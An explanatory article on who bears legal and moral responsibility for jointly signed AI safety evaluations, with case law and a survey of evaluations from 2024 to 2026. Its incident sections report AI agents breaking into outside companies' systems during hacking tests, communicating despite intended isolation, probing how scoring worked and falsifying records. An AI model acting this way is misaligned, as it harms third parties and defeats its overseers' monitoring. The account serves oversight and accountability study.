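# Responsibility for jointly signed AI safety evaluations and safety cases

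## Joint signatures and the kinds of responsibility they create

AI developers often bring in outside organisations to help assess whether a model is safe, and some of the resulting documents carry several names. A joint signature is any arrangement in which two or more people or organisations (the signatories) vouch for the same document or conclusion. It gives readers more reason to trust the conclusion than the developer's word alone, but it leaves open who must answer if the conclusion is false, to whom, and for how much.

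Suppose a developer and two independent evaluators sign a statement that a new model is safe to release. A hospital group reads the statement, buys access and lets software agents built on the model manage its drug orders. Six months later, a flaw in the model makes the agents corrupt orders across the group. Patients are injured and the hospitals lose weeks of income, at a total cost of $100 million. The developer goes bankrupt, and investors who bought its shares after reading the same statement lose their money.

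The NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, listed the sharing of AI liability among the unresolved questions in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024). It also asked whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits only to the clients who pay them or to the public as well. The European Union drafted a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). A court in London or New York would therefore look largely to older rules that judges developed for accountants, banks and inspectors.

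### What the signatories put their names to

A safety evaluation is a test or review of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. An evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An audit compares a developer's statements or practices with a standard and ends in an opinion. An auditor might check, for example, whether the company ran the tests that its own policy requires. People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the difference matters for liability because an evaluator reports what happened in a test, while an auditor tells readers how far they can rely on somebody else's statement.

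A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a current model. Its top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, defined as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model would be unable to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes evaluation results, a report from outside testers who attacked the system, and expert advice on which capabilities would be dangerous. A safety case also has a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer typically writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make decisions. Because the top claim rests on many smaller ones, different organisations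 can vouch for different claims.

Organisations commonly share responsibility for an assessment in one of four ways. They can all sign one report, but then the signatures don't show whose work supports which sentence. They can run one exercise together and publish separate reports, each vouching for its own findings. A lead signatory can answer for the whole assessment while subcontractors do parts of the work. Or the developer can make the safety claim itself and attach an assessor's opinion, as a company attaches an accountant's certificate to its balance sheet.

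The arrangement affects who has promised what, but it does not settle liability. Two assessors who sign separate documents can still both face claims from the same victim. In *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), decided by the English Court of Appeal, a man had built an aircraft from a kit, an inspector had approved the work and certified the aircraft as airworthy, and an association had issued the certificate of fitness for flight. The aircraft crashed and injured a passenger. The court held that the inspector and the association each owed the passenger a duty of care, although they had done different jobs and signed different documents.

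A lead signatory can less easily shift responsibility to others, at least where its own people did the work. In 1931 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo held an accounting firm responsible for how its subordinates had carried out an audit that the partners had delegated. It is harder to hold a lead signatory responsible for the work of independent subcontractors, because the common law does not usually make a client liable for an independent contractor's negligence. A lead signatory that intends to take responsibility for subcontracted tests should therefore say so in the assessment.

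### How an assessment proves false

*Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (Cardozo, 1931) is also the best illustration of why knowing that an assessment was false tells us so little about who is responsible. The accountants had certified a balance sheet that put the net worth of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, at about $1.07 million, when the company was insolvent. An employee had entered a fictitious $706,843 due from customers in the ledger, a junior accountant had added it to the total, and the evidence suggested that nobody at the accounting firm had ever checked it. A lender advanced money in reliance on the certificate and lost it.

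In the certificate, the accountants stated as fact that the balance sheet agreed with the company's accounts, and gave their opinion that it presented a true view of the company's condition. Cardozo treated the factual statement severely. Because fraud includes "the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none", sincere belief does not excuse certifying something one has not checked. An opinion can also be fraudulent if its grounds are so flimsy that the person giving it cannot have believed it. An evaluator that certifies "we tested the safeguards against these attacks" without running the tests has lied about a fact, even if it was confident that the safeguards would hold.

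In a careless error, by contrast, the signatory believes what it signs but has not taken reasonable care to find out whether it is true. The accountants in *Ultramares* argued in their defense that they had relied on sampling. They had examined about 200 invoices, but did not claim that these included any of the seventeen behind the fictitious entry. Cardozo accepted sampling as a check on accounts entered in the usual course of business, but not on a large late entry that nothing in the other books supported. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if it ran a standard set of tests and ignored a strange result in the logs.

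A signatory can take proper care and still be wrong, for example by using the best tests available and missing a capability that nobody yet knew how to bring out. Cardozo warned juries about "the wisdom that is born after the event", and a reasonable judgement is not negligent just because it turned out badly. But following common practice does not by itself make a judgement reasonable. Kierans and colleagues recall an American case of 1932 in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake. An evaluator that skipped a cheap and informative test could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors skipped it too.

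A statement can also be true when signed and false by the time someone relies on it, because developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and relax safeguards. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for this with a margin that includes a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompting. Once the model passes that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Whether a signatory has to warn readers in the meantime depends on its relationship with them. Cardozo discussed a railway company that stored goods for an importer and misstated which warehouse they were in, so the importer's insurance did not cover them. He said the company had "a continuing duty to correct" such a mistake. An evaluator that monitors a model after release is probably closer to the railway's position than one that only delivers a dated report.

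### Answering to victims, to the state and to each other

Someone who has suffered a loss can bring a civil claim for compensation, and must show that the signatory owed them a duty, broke it and so caused the loss. Signatories are also responsible to the state. A regulator can fine a company, and a prosecutor can charge it or its staff, for a false statement that has harmed nobody, and the fine goes to the treasury. The signatories also answer to one another under their contracts, which may set out who does which tests, who reimburses whom, and the most each can be made to pay the others. The outcomes can differ, so an evaluator could owe the investors in the hospital example nothing, but still be fined by a regulator for the same statement and have a good claim against the developer for concealing test results.

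Moral responsibility is wider than any of these, and harder to assign when many people took part. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government: so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and by what they knew or should have known, and he did not think the presence of other contributors was an excuse in itself. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top, regardless of what that person did, and blaming the group as a whole, which tends to excuse each member.

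The hospital example has the same structure. The developer released the model because two evaluators had approved it. The first evaluator tested only for hacking and assumed that its partner had covered the rest, while the second relied on data from the first. Each account may be accurate, but nobody examined whether agents would handle drug orders correctly. On Thompson's view, each signatory still has to explain why it signed a general statement that the model was safe when it knew how little of the work it had done itself.

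### When a reader who lost money can sue

The civil claim is the hardest of these to predict, because the person who lost money usually had no contract with the evaluators. In *Ultramares*, the accountants knew that the importer would show their certificate to lenders and gave it 32 numbered copies, but they had not been told about this particular lender. A jury awarded the lender $187,576 for negligence, and New York's highest court set the award aside. Judge Cardozo feared that a single slip would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He saw no reason to protect them from the consequences of deceit, so the court sent the fraud claim back for a new trial.

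He distinguished an earlier case, *Glanzer v. Shepard*, in which public weighers had certified the weight of a load of beans and given the buyer a copy of the certificate. The weighers had to repay the buyer for their mistake because the certificate's whole purpose was to inform him. The importer's balance sheet, by contrast, was mainly for the importer's own use.

British law draws a similar line. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agent asked, through its bank, whether a client was creditworthy, and lost money after the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, accepted that a person who voluntarily takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who relies on it, even without a contract. The agent still lost the case because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility", according to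 isurv's *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, a case summary for surveyors.

*Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), a House of Lords decision, then limited who may rely on a statement. Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity and then taken it over, relying on accounts that it said the auditors had checked negligently. The judges confined liability to statements made to a known recipient for a specific purpose the maker knew about, and only where the recipient relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The purpose of a statutory audit was to let shareholders exercise their rights at the general meeting, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares, so Caparo's claim failed both as an outside investor and as an existing shareholder.

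The UK Supreme Court applied this strictly in *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018). An Italian bank had vouched for a gambler's credit up to £1.6 million, although it held no account for him. The casino lost £802,940. It had sent its enquiry through an associated company to keep the purpose private, and the bank had never heard of the casino. Lord Sumption held that the bank owed the casino no duty of care. He reasoned that knowing a statement may be passed on is not enough, and that whoever makes the statement must know that its purpose includes reliance by the person who later sues.

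American courts often turn to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that has no force until a court adopts it. Section 552 covers false information supplied to guide others in their business. As quoted in *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a chapter on Arizona law, it makes a professional liable for financial loss caused by "justifiable reliance" on the information if the professional failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it. The claimant must belong to a limited group whom the professional meant to guide, or whom the professional knew the client meant to guide. Citing the official commentary, the court in *Pahre v. Auditor of State* explained that the professional need not know the claimant individually. This rule allows more people to sue than *Ultramares* did, but it still excludes those whose reliance was merely foreseeable.

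Under these rules, the hospital group in the example has a reasonable claim for its lost income if the evaluators knew that the developer wanted the statement in order to sell the model to hospitals. Investors who found the statement on a website probably have no claim unless they can prove fraud. Legislation can change the result, as section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 does for experts who let a company use their work in the document it uses to sell securities.

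### Why physical injury is different

The injured patients never read the safety statement, but that matters much less for them. Section 324A of the same Restatement covers a person who undertakes a service for someone else and should recognise that it is necessary to protect third parties. That person is liable for physical harm caused by a lack of reasonable care if the carelessness increased the risk, if the person had taken over a duty that the client owed to the victim, or if the harm resulted from the client's or the victim's reliance on the service. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Charles Grogan v. Daniel Uggla, et al* (2017) reproduces an illustration from the commentary. A company hires an inspector to check its elevator, the inspector carelessly reports that it is in good condition, and the elevator falls and injures a worker. The inspector is liable to the worker even though they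 had no contract, and the worker need not have seen the report.

Courts have applied the principle to many kinds of inspection. In *Hill v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty Company*, a federal appeals court allowed a claim under Florida law that careless inspections had failed to reveal a hotel was unsafe for guests. The Tennessee judges found that most courts use section 324A in such cases.

Several reasons explain the difference. Cardozo contrasted a dangerous product, which releases a physical force, with "the explosive power resident in words". An elevator can hurt only the people in or near it, whereas any number of strangers can copy a certificate and rely on it in transactions of any size. A lender can also ask for its own investigation or charge more interest to cover the risk. A hospital patient has no such option, and the law has long protected life and health more than money.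 The argument about numbers is weaker for AI, since a single flaw in a model supplied to millions of users can injure people in many places at once. A court might respond by narrowing evaluators' duty, though the reasons for protecting people from physical injury would remain.

The duty extends only as far as the work the inspector took on. In the Tennessee case, a guest at a party fell from a second-storey deck when the railing gave way. The builder had attached the railing with interior finishing nails, and the home inspector hired by the buyer before the purchase had not noticed. The guest argued that the inspector should have found the building code violation. A majority of the judges held that he had never undertaken a code inspection. He had agreed only to a visual check of the house as it stood on that date, for the sole benefit of the client. An evaluator that had agreed to test only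 for hacking would make the same argument against the patients.

Its signature could undermine the argument. The guest also relied on section 311 of the Restatement, which covers careless false information that leads to physical harm. The Tennessee Supreme Court rejected the claim because the inspector had failed to mention the railing but had never called it safe. The court contrasted him with an inspector who certifies that a defective boiler is safe. Three organisations that sign the sentence "this model is safe to release" look more like the boiler inspector.

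### Dividing a $100 million loss

Assume now that all three signatories are liable to the patients and hospitals, and that a court puts 70% of the fault on the developer, 20% on the first evaluator and 10% on the second. The developer is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $100 million from any liable party. If they collect it from the first evaluator, that evaluator can seek contribution, which is a claim by a party that has paid more than its share against the others who are liable. It can recover $10 million from the second evaluator, but its $70 million claim against the developer is worthless, so it ends up paying $90 million for 20% of the fault. Some legal systems reduce this burden by dividing the missing share among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault. The first evaluator has twice the second's fault, so they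 would bear about $66.7 million and $33.3 million respectively.

Under proportionate liability, each party pays only for its own fault. The evaluators pay $20 million and $10 million, and the victims do not recover the other $70 million.

Some American states have an intermediate rule. In Texas, for instance, a defendant generally becomes liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault is above 50%. Here only the developer's share is that large, and the developer has no money, so the victims again receive $30 million.

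| Rule | First evaluator pays | Second evaluator pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, missing share spread by fault | $66.7 million | $33.3 million | $100 million |
| Proportionate | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Whole loss only above 50% fault | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |

The 50% rule protects victims when a minor party is insolvent, but not when the main party is. If the developer were solvent and the second evaluator bankrupt, the victims could recover the full $100 million from the developer, compared with $90 million under proportionate liability.

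Under joint and several liability, the parties at fault bear the risk that one of them is insolvent, which seems fairer than leaving that risk with an injured patient. But an evaluator that earned a modest fee and played a small part in the mistake could end up paying almost all of the damages, so it might refuse the work or charge heavily for the risk. The evaluators' resources may matter more than the liability rule. If each had $15 million in assets and insurance, the victims would receive $30 million under joint and several liability and $25 million under proportionate liability, so the $70 million gap in the table would shrink to $5 million.

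A liability cap in an evaluator's contract with the developer does not bind outsiders. If the first evaluator's contract caps its liability at $1 million, the cap limits what the developer can claim, but the patients never agreed to it and can still sue for the full amount the law allows. The Tennessee judges quoted a New York judgment under which a contract's terms do not bind an outsider, but the limited scope of the work is relevant to whether the inspector owed the outsider a duty at all. English law is similar. In an appeal reported by Estates Gazette, a builder had validly excluded liability to its own client for financial loss, but the judges described the duty to avoid personal injury as extending beyond the client.

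A disclaimer in the safety statement itself is more useful to an evaluator than a cap in a private agreement, because readers see it before they rely on the statement. A disclaimer defeated the claim in *Hedley Byrne*. It would be much weaker against the patients, who did not rely on any statement, and in Britain the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The first evaluator might also have obtained an indemnity, a promise by the developer to reimburse whatever the evaluator had to pay to victims. With the developer bankrupt, that promise would be worth little more than the evaluator's claim for contribution.

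## Joint evaluations of AI models, 2024 to 2026

None of the best-known joint exercises between 2024 and 2026 produced a document like the one in the hospital example, in which a developer and outside evaluators jointly state that a model is safe. Two exercises did put several organisations' names to the same findings. The American and British governments' testing institutes published joint reports on two models in late 2024, and researchers from two nonprofits wrote one report in August 2026 about an attack by OpenAI's software agents on another company. In both cases, the signatories vouched for what they had tested or seen and did not declare any model safe.

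### Governments and rival developers as testers

In November 2024 the two governments' AI safety institutes reported on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic, which they had tested before its release. A month later they did the same for OpenAI's o1. They tested both models for dangerous skill in biology, hacking and software development, and also tried to get around Claude's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and labelled its own results, so readers would know which one to ask about a given result. For example, the American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model it had tested.

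The institutes called their findings preliminary because their time and resources had been limited, and they did not judge whether either model was safe to release. Anthropic and OpenAI each made that decision. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a separate account of further work with the institutes, including the weaknesses the institutes had found.

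OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Each company wrote its own report, so neither vouched for the other's findings. Samuel Bowman and his colleagues at Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude models or better. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. Anthropic's team cautioned against exact comparisons because it knew its own models better than OpenAI's. Rivals have a motive to find each other's faults, but they also have a reason to be lenient when each is about to publish a report on the other.

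METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how they behave, has come closer to sharing a conclusion about safety. In October 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed with that conclusion while disputing parts of the reasoning. METR was giving an opinion on Anthropic's claim and had not set out to repeat all of Anthropic's work, so anyone relying on the opinion was still relying heavily on Anthropic's evidence.

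### Two reports on one attack

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Two reports followed on August 26. OpenAI wrote one and had asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, to write the other. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

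*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists three signatories: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. Another published wording of the same opening describes Greenblatt as a Redwood staff member "contracting with METR", and CNBC (2026) likewise counted two METR employees and a contractor. The difference could matter if someone sued over a mistake. If Greenblatt was working for METR, Redwood could argue that it had not taken on any of the work or vouched for the document, even though the press routinely calls it a METR and Redwood report.

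The authors found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They also found that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The authors drew no conclusion about whether OpenAI's models or testing arrangements were safe, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that.

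OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions on July 29. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the attackers had got, and whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the right repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which METR had recently called central to any serious investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

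OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and almost everything they read came from July 7 or later. That range excluded related activity as early as May and further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, both of which OpenAI had disclosed.

### What the investigators could see and publish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they significantly expanded and revised their report as a result. They read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, mostly with the help of AI, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model behind roughly 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers.

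METR accepted no fee, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000 and needed to read so much material in six days. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators said that it made errors, could conceivably have misled them on purpose, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of the records, apparently as small experiments.

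Wijk and colleagues could still check some of the evidence themselves. To test whether OpenAI had given them most of the relevant records, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' exchanges and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody there had removed anything from those records, though they also noticed no sign of removals.

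OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used. The authors were allowed to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and they said it had not. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the authors made changes in response.

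They knew that METR needs good relations with developers and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They wrote that these concerns had affected their judgement in drafting and editing, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Readers can allow for this bias, but they cannot tell which sentences were softened because of it.

### What OpenAI said in its own name

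The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* carries only OpenAI's name. In it, OpenAI said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped to validate key findings, and that the work of METR and Redwood had informed its analysis. The METR and Redwood investigators had not seen the report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims, so readers would be wrong to take the mention of their work as an endorsement. OpenAI described CrowdStrike's role only in general terms, so readers cannot tell which findings CrowdStrike would defend.

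OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted its staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to a hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It took the system offline but resumed the evaluations on July 7. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems took place between July 11 and 13. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios reported more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed warnings and failed to act on them.

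In a negligence claim by Hugging Face, what OpenAI's staff knew on June 27 and July 5 would probably matter more than the agents' reasoning on July 11. The outside investigators had agreed to study the agents but not the company's response. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing facts against its own interest, but readers have only the company's own account of what its staff knew and how it responded.

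In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could refuse the same people access next time. Another complained that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. A third replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first set of data proved inadequate. All three have a point. The investigators' judgement was largely their own, but the investigation itself was less independent, because OpenAI controlled the questions and the evidence and had the final say over confidential material.

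According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the developer, in November 2026 and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

### When the tester's own work causes harm

OpenAI ran the Hugging Face tests itself. Irregular, an outside company that tests the hacking skills of leading developers' models, ran the tests in other cases in 2026, and its mistake helped models reach real businesses. During its tests, models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all got into outside organisations' systems after receiving internet access that the developers said they had not intended. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described its Irregular case as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

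Anthropic disclosed its cases on July 30. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered three companies' systems and that Anthropic attributed the internet access to a "misunderstanding" involving Irregular. Meta disclosed one case on August 5, and its spokesperson was more direct, blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Unlike a misconfiguration, which is one party's mistake, a misunderstanding usually involves both parties, so a court dividing a loss between Anthropic and Irregular would want to know what each had told the other about internet access.

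Irregular did not deny that its set-up was at fault. It confirmed that the Meta case had the same cause as the earlier ones, according to *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026). But it also played down what had happened. It said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no open issues left to fix.

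Google's models entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The company stressed that its Gemini model had mistaken the sites for part of the test and had stopped each time. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That explanation is weak from the three companies' point of view, because the model had already entered their systems before it stopped.

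The developers appear to have informed the victims. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It told Irregular and the affected companies on July 27. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed anything before that week. In a statement quoted in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google said it had made sure the three affected companies knew and had worked with its testing partner on changes to the process. Meta did not say in its press statements who had informed the organisation whose systems its model had entered.

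Irregular said it had informed all the affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anthropic's account is that it informed Irregular. Both may be true, since Irregular could have heard from Anthropic and then warned its other clients. If so, Anthropic's search of its own records, rather than Irregular's monitoring, revealed the whole series of incidents about two months after the Google cases.

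None of these public statements mentions compensation for the companies or reimbursement by Irregular to its clients. The developers' contracts with Irregular may well settle the question of reimbursement, but a claim from the victims would depend on how carefully Irregular and the developer had set up and monitored the tests. The developer could invoke the usual rule on independent contractors. The victims could reply that the developer had supplied a model capable of the break-in and had some duty to supervise the work.

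Politicians have tended to side with the victim. A letter to Meta posted on a U.S. Senate (2026) website in August acknowledged Irregular's mistake but questioned Meta's safeguards, its ability to spot unusual behaviour, and how it authorised weaker protections during tests.

The episode also weakens the idea that an evaluation with more names on it has been checked more thoroughly. Irregular confirmed that all the breaches came from the same issue, so a single faulty arrangement had affected four developers' tests. If each developer had cited an Irregular evaluation in its own safety case, a regulator would have seen four documents from four competitors and might have assumed that they were independent.

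### Promises to let evaluators inside

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months with access closer to an employee's, instead of testing a finished model from outside. Embedding could remove some of the limits METR and Redwood had faced, depending on the terms.

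Anthropic was the first to act, working with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would supply the staff. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly because it was urgent, although it thought funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a commercial arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. When NPR asked about this for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address the conflict. METR and other nonprofits were discussing trials at Anthropic that they would fund themselves.

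OpenAI published its own principles for assessors that month. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. But a deployer who relies on the model during the delay doesn't know about the problems the evaluator has found. An evaluator that agrees to wait should therefore settle in advance what happens if a problem is already hurting people.

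On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord, promising to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". No evaluator signed it, and it contains promises about future conduct but no findings about any model. The companies do not share responsibility under the accord, which makes each one "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

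The following month, OpenAI dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. The public statements do not establish who is right. A company may legitimately discipline people who leak secrets, but those secrets may be what an evaluator most needs to know. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will probably volunteer less information, and evaluators cannot measure what they withhold.

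### The contracts of November 2026

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will carry out two assessments during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, one of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and one of monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns, according to ITPro. OpenAI described this work as complementing its safety cases, so the assessors will provide evidence alongside an argument that OpenAI makes in its own name.

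Apollo's terms with OpenAI show most clearly how the parties have divided responsibility. The blogger thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, each with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

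Critics say that this falls well short of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

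The agreements improve on the August investigation in some respects. Four months is far longer than six days, the assessors will see some systems while OpenAI is still training them, and Apollo has a written right to report what it could not do. The approval rule for employees is harder to defend. It protects trade secrets, but it also lets the company learn which staff have tried to raise a concern.

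### What an evaluator can fairly vouch for

An evaluator can vouch most safely for its own tests, provided that it says which model it tested and under what conditions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology, had agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test the Astra model before release, but it received four, NPR reported. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its evaluation and published the reason. If it had reported only that it found no serious problem, readers would have overestimated how thoroughly it had tested the model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

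The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes between rerunning a developer's tests, examining their design, and checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that a reviewer who only examines the design will not catch mistakes in how the developer ran the tests. Such a reviewer can honestly write, "The argument is sound if the reported results are correct." The condition belongs in the sentence that readers are likely to quote, since a board member or journalist may never reach an appendix on limitations.

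Claims that something has never happened are the hardest to support. One of the four claims that Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To confirm this, Apollo would need complete records of that use and a reliable way to recognise an attempt. It could more fairly report what share of the records it searched, how it searched them, and that it found no attempt. The sampling exercise in the Hugging Face investigation shows how an evaluator can estimate that share itself instead of relying on the developer's figure.

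Money and access affect what evaluators are willing to write, even without requests for changes. Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, by her account, that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. In September more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. A second group with equal access could expose what the first had missed or softened, which adding a second signatory to the same report would not do.

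Even if evaluators had full access, the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools to back them up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An evaluator with no power to delay a release should be held responsible for giving a false account of its own work, and for staying silent about a danger it had found and was free to report, but not for the release itself.

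Where only the developer holds the information, an evaluator should name the developer as its source. An evaluator that certifies that it saw every relevant record, when it only accepted the developer's assurance, is in the position of the accountants in *Ultramares*. If the evaluator attributes the assurance to the developer, the developer must answer for it if it proves false. OpenAI's formal attestations could work this way, because they turn an employee's informal remark into a statement by the company. However, OpenAI must be willing to make them. When it refuses, Apollo can tell readers that an employee's account is missing and how that limits its conclusions, but neither organisation will have vouched for what the employee said.

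## Joint audits of company accounts in France and elsewhere

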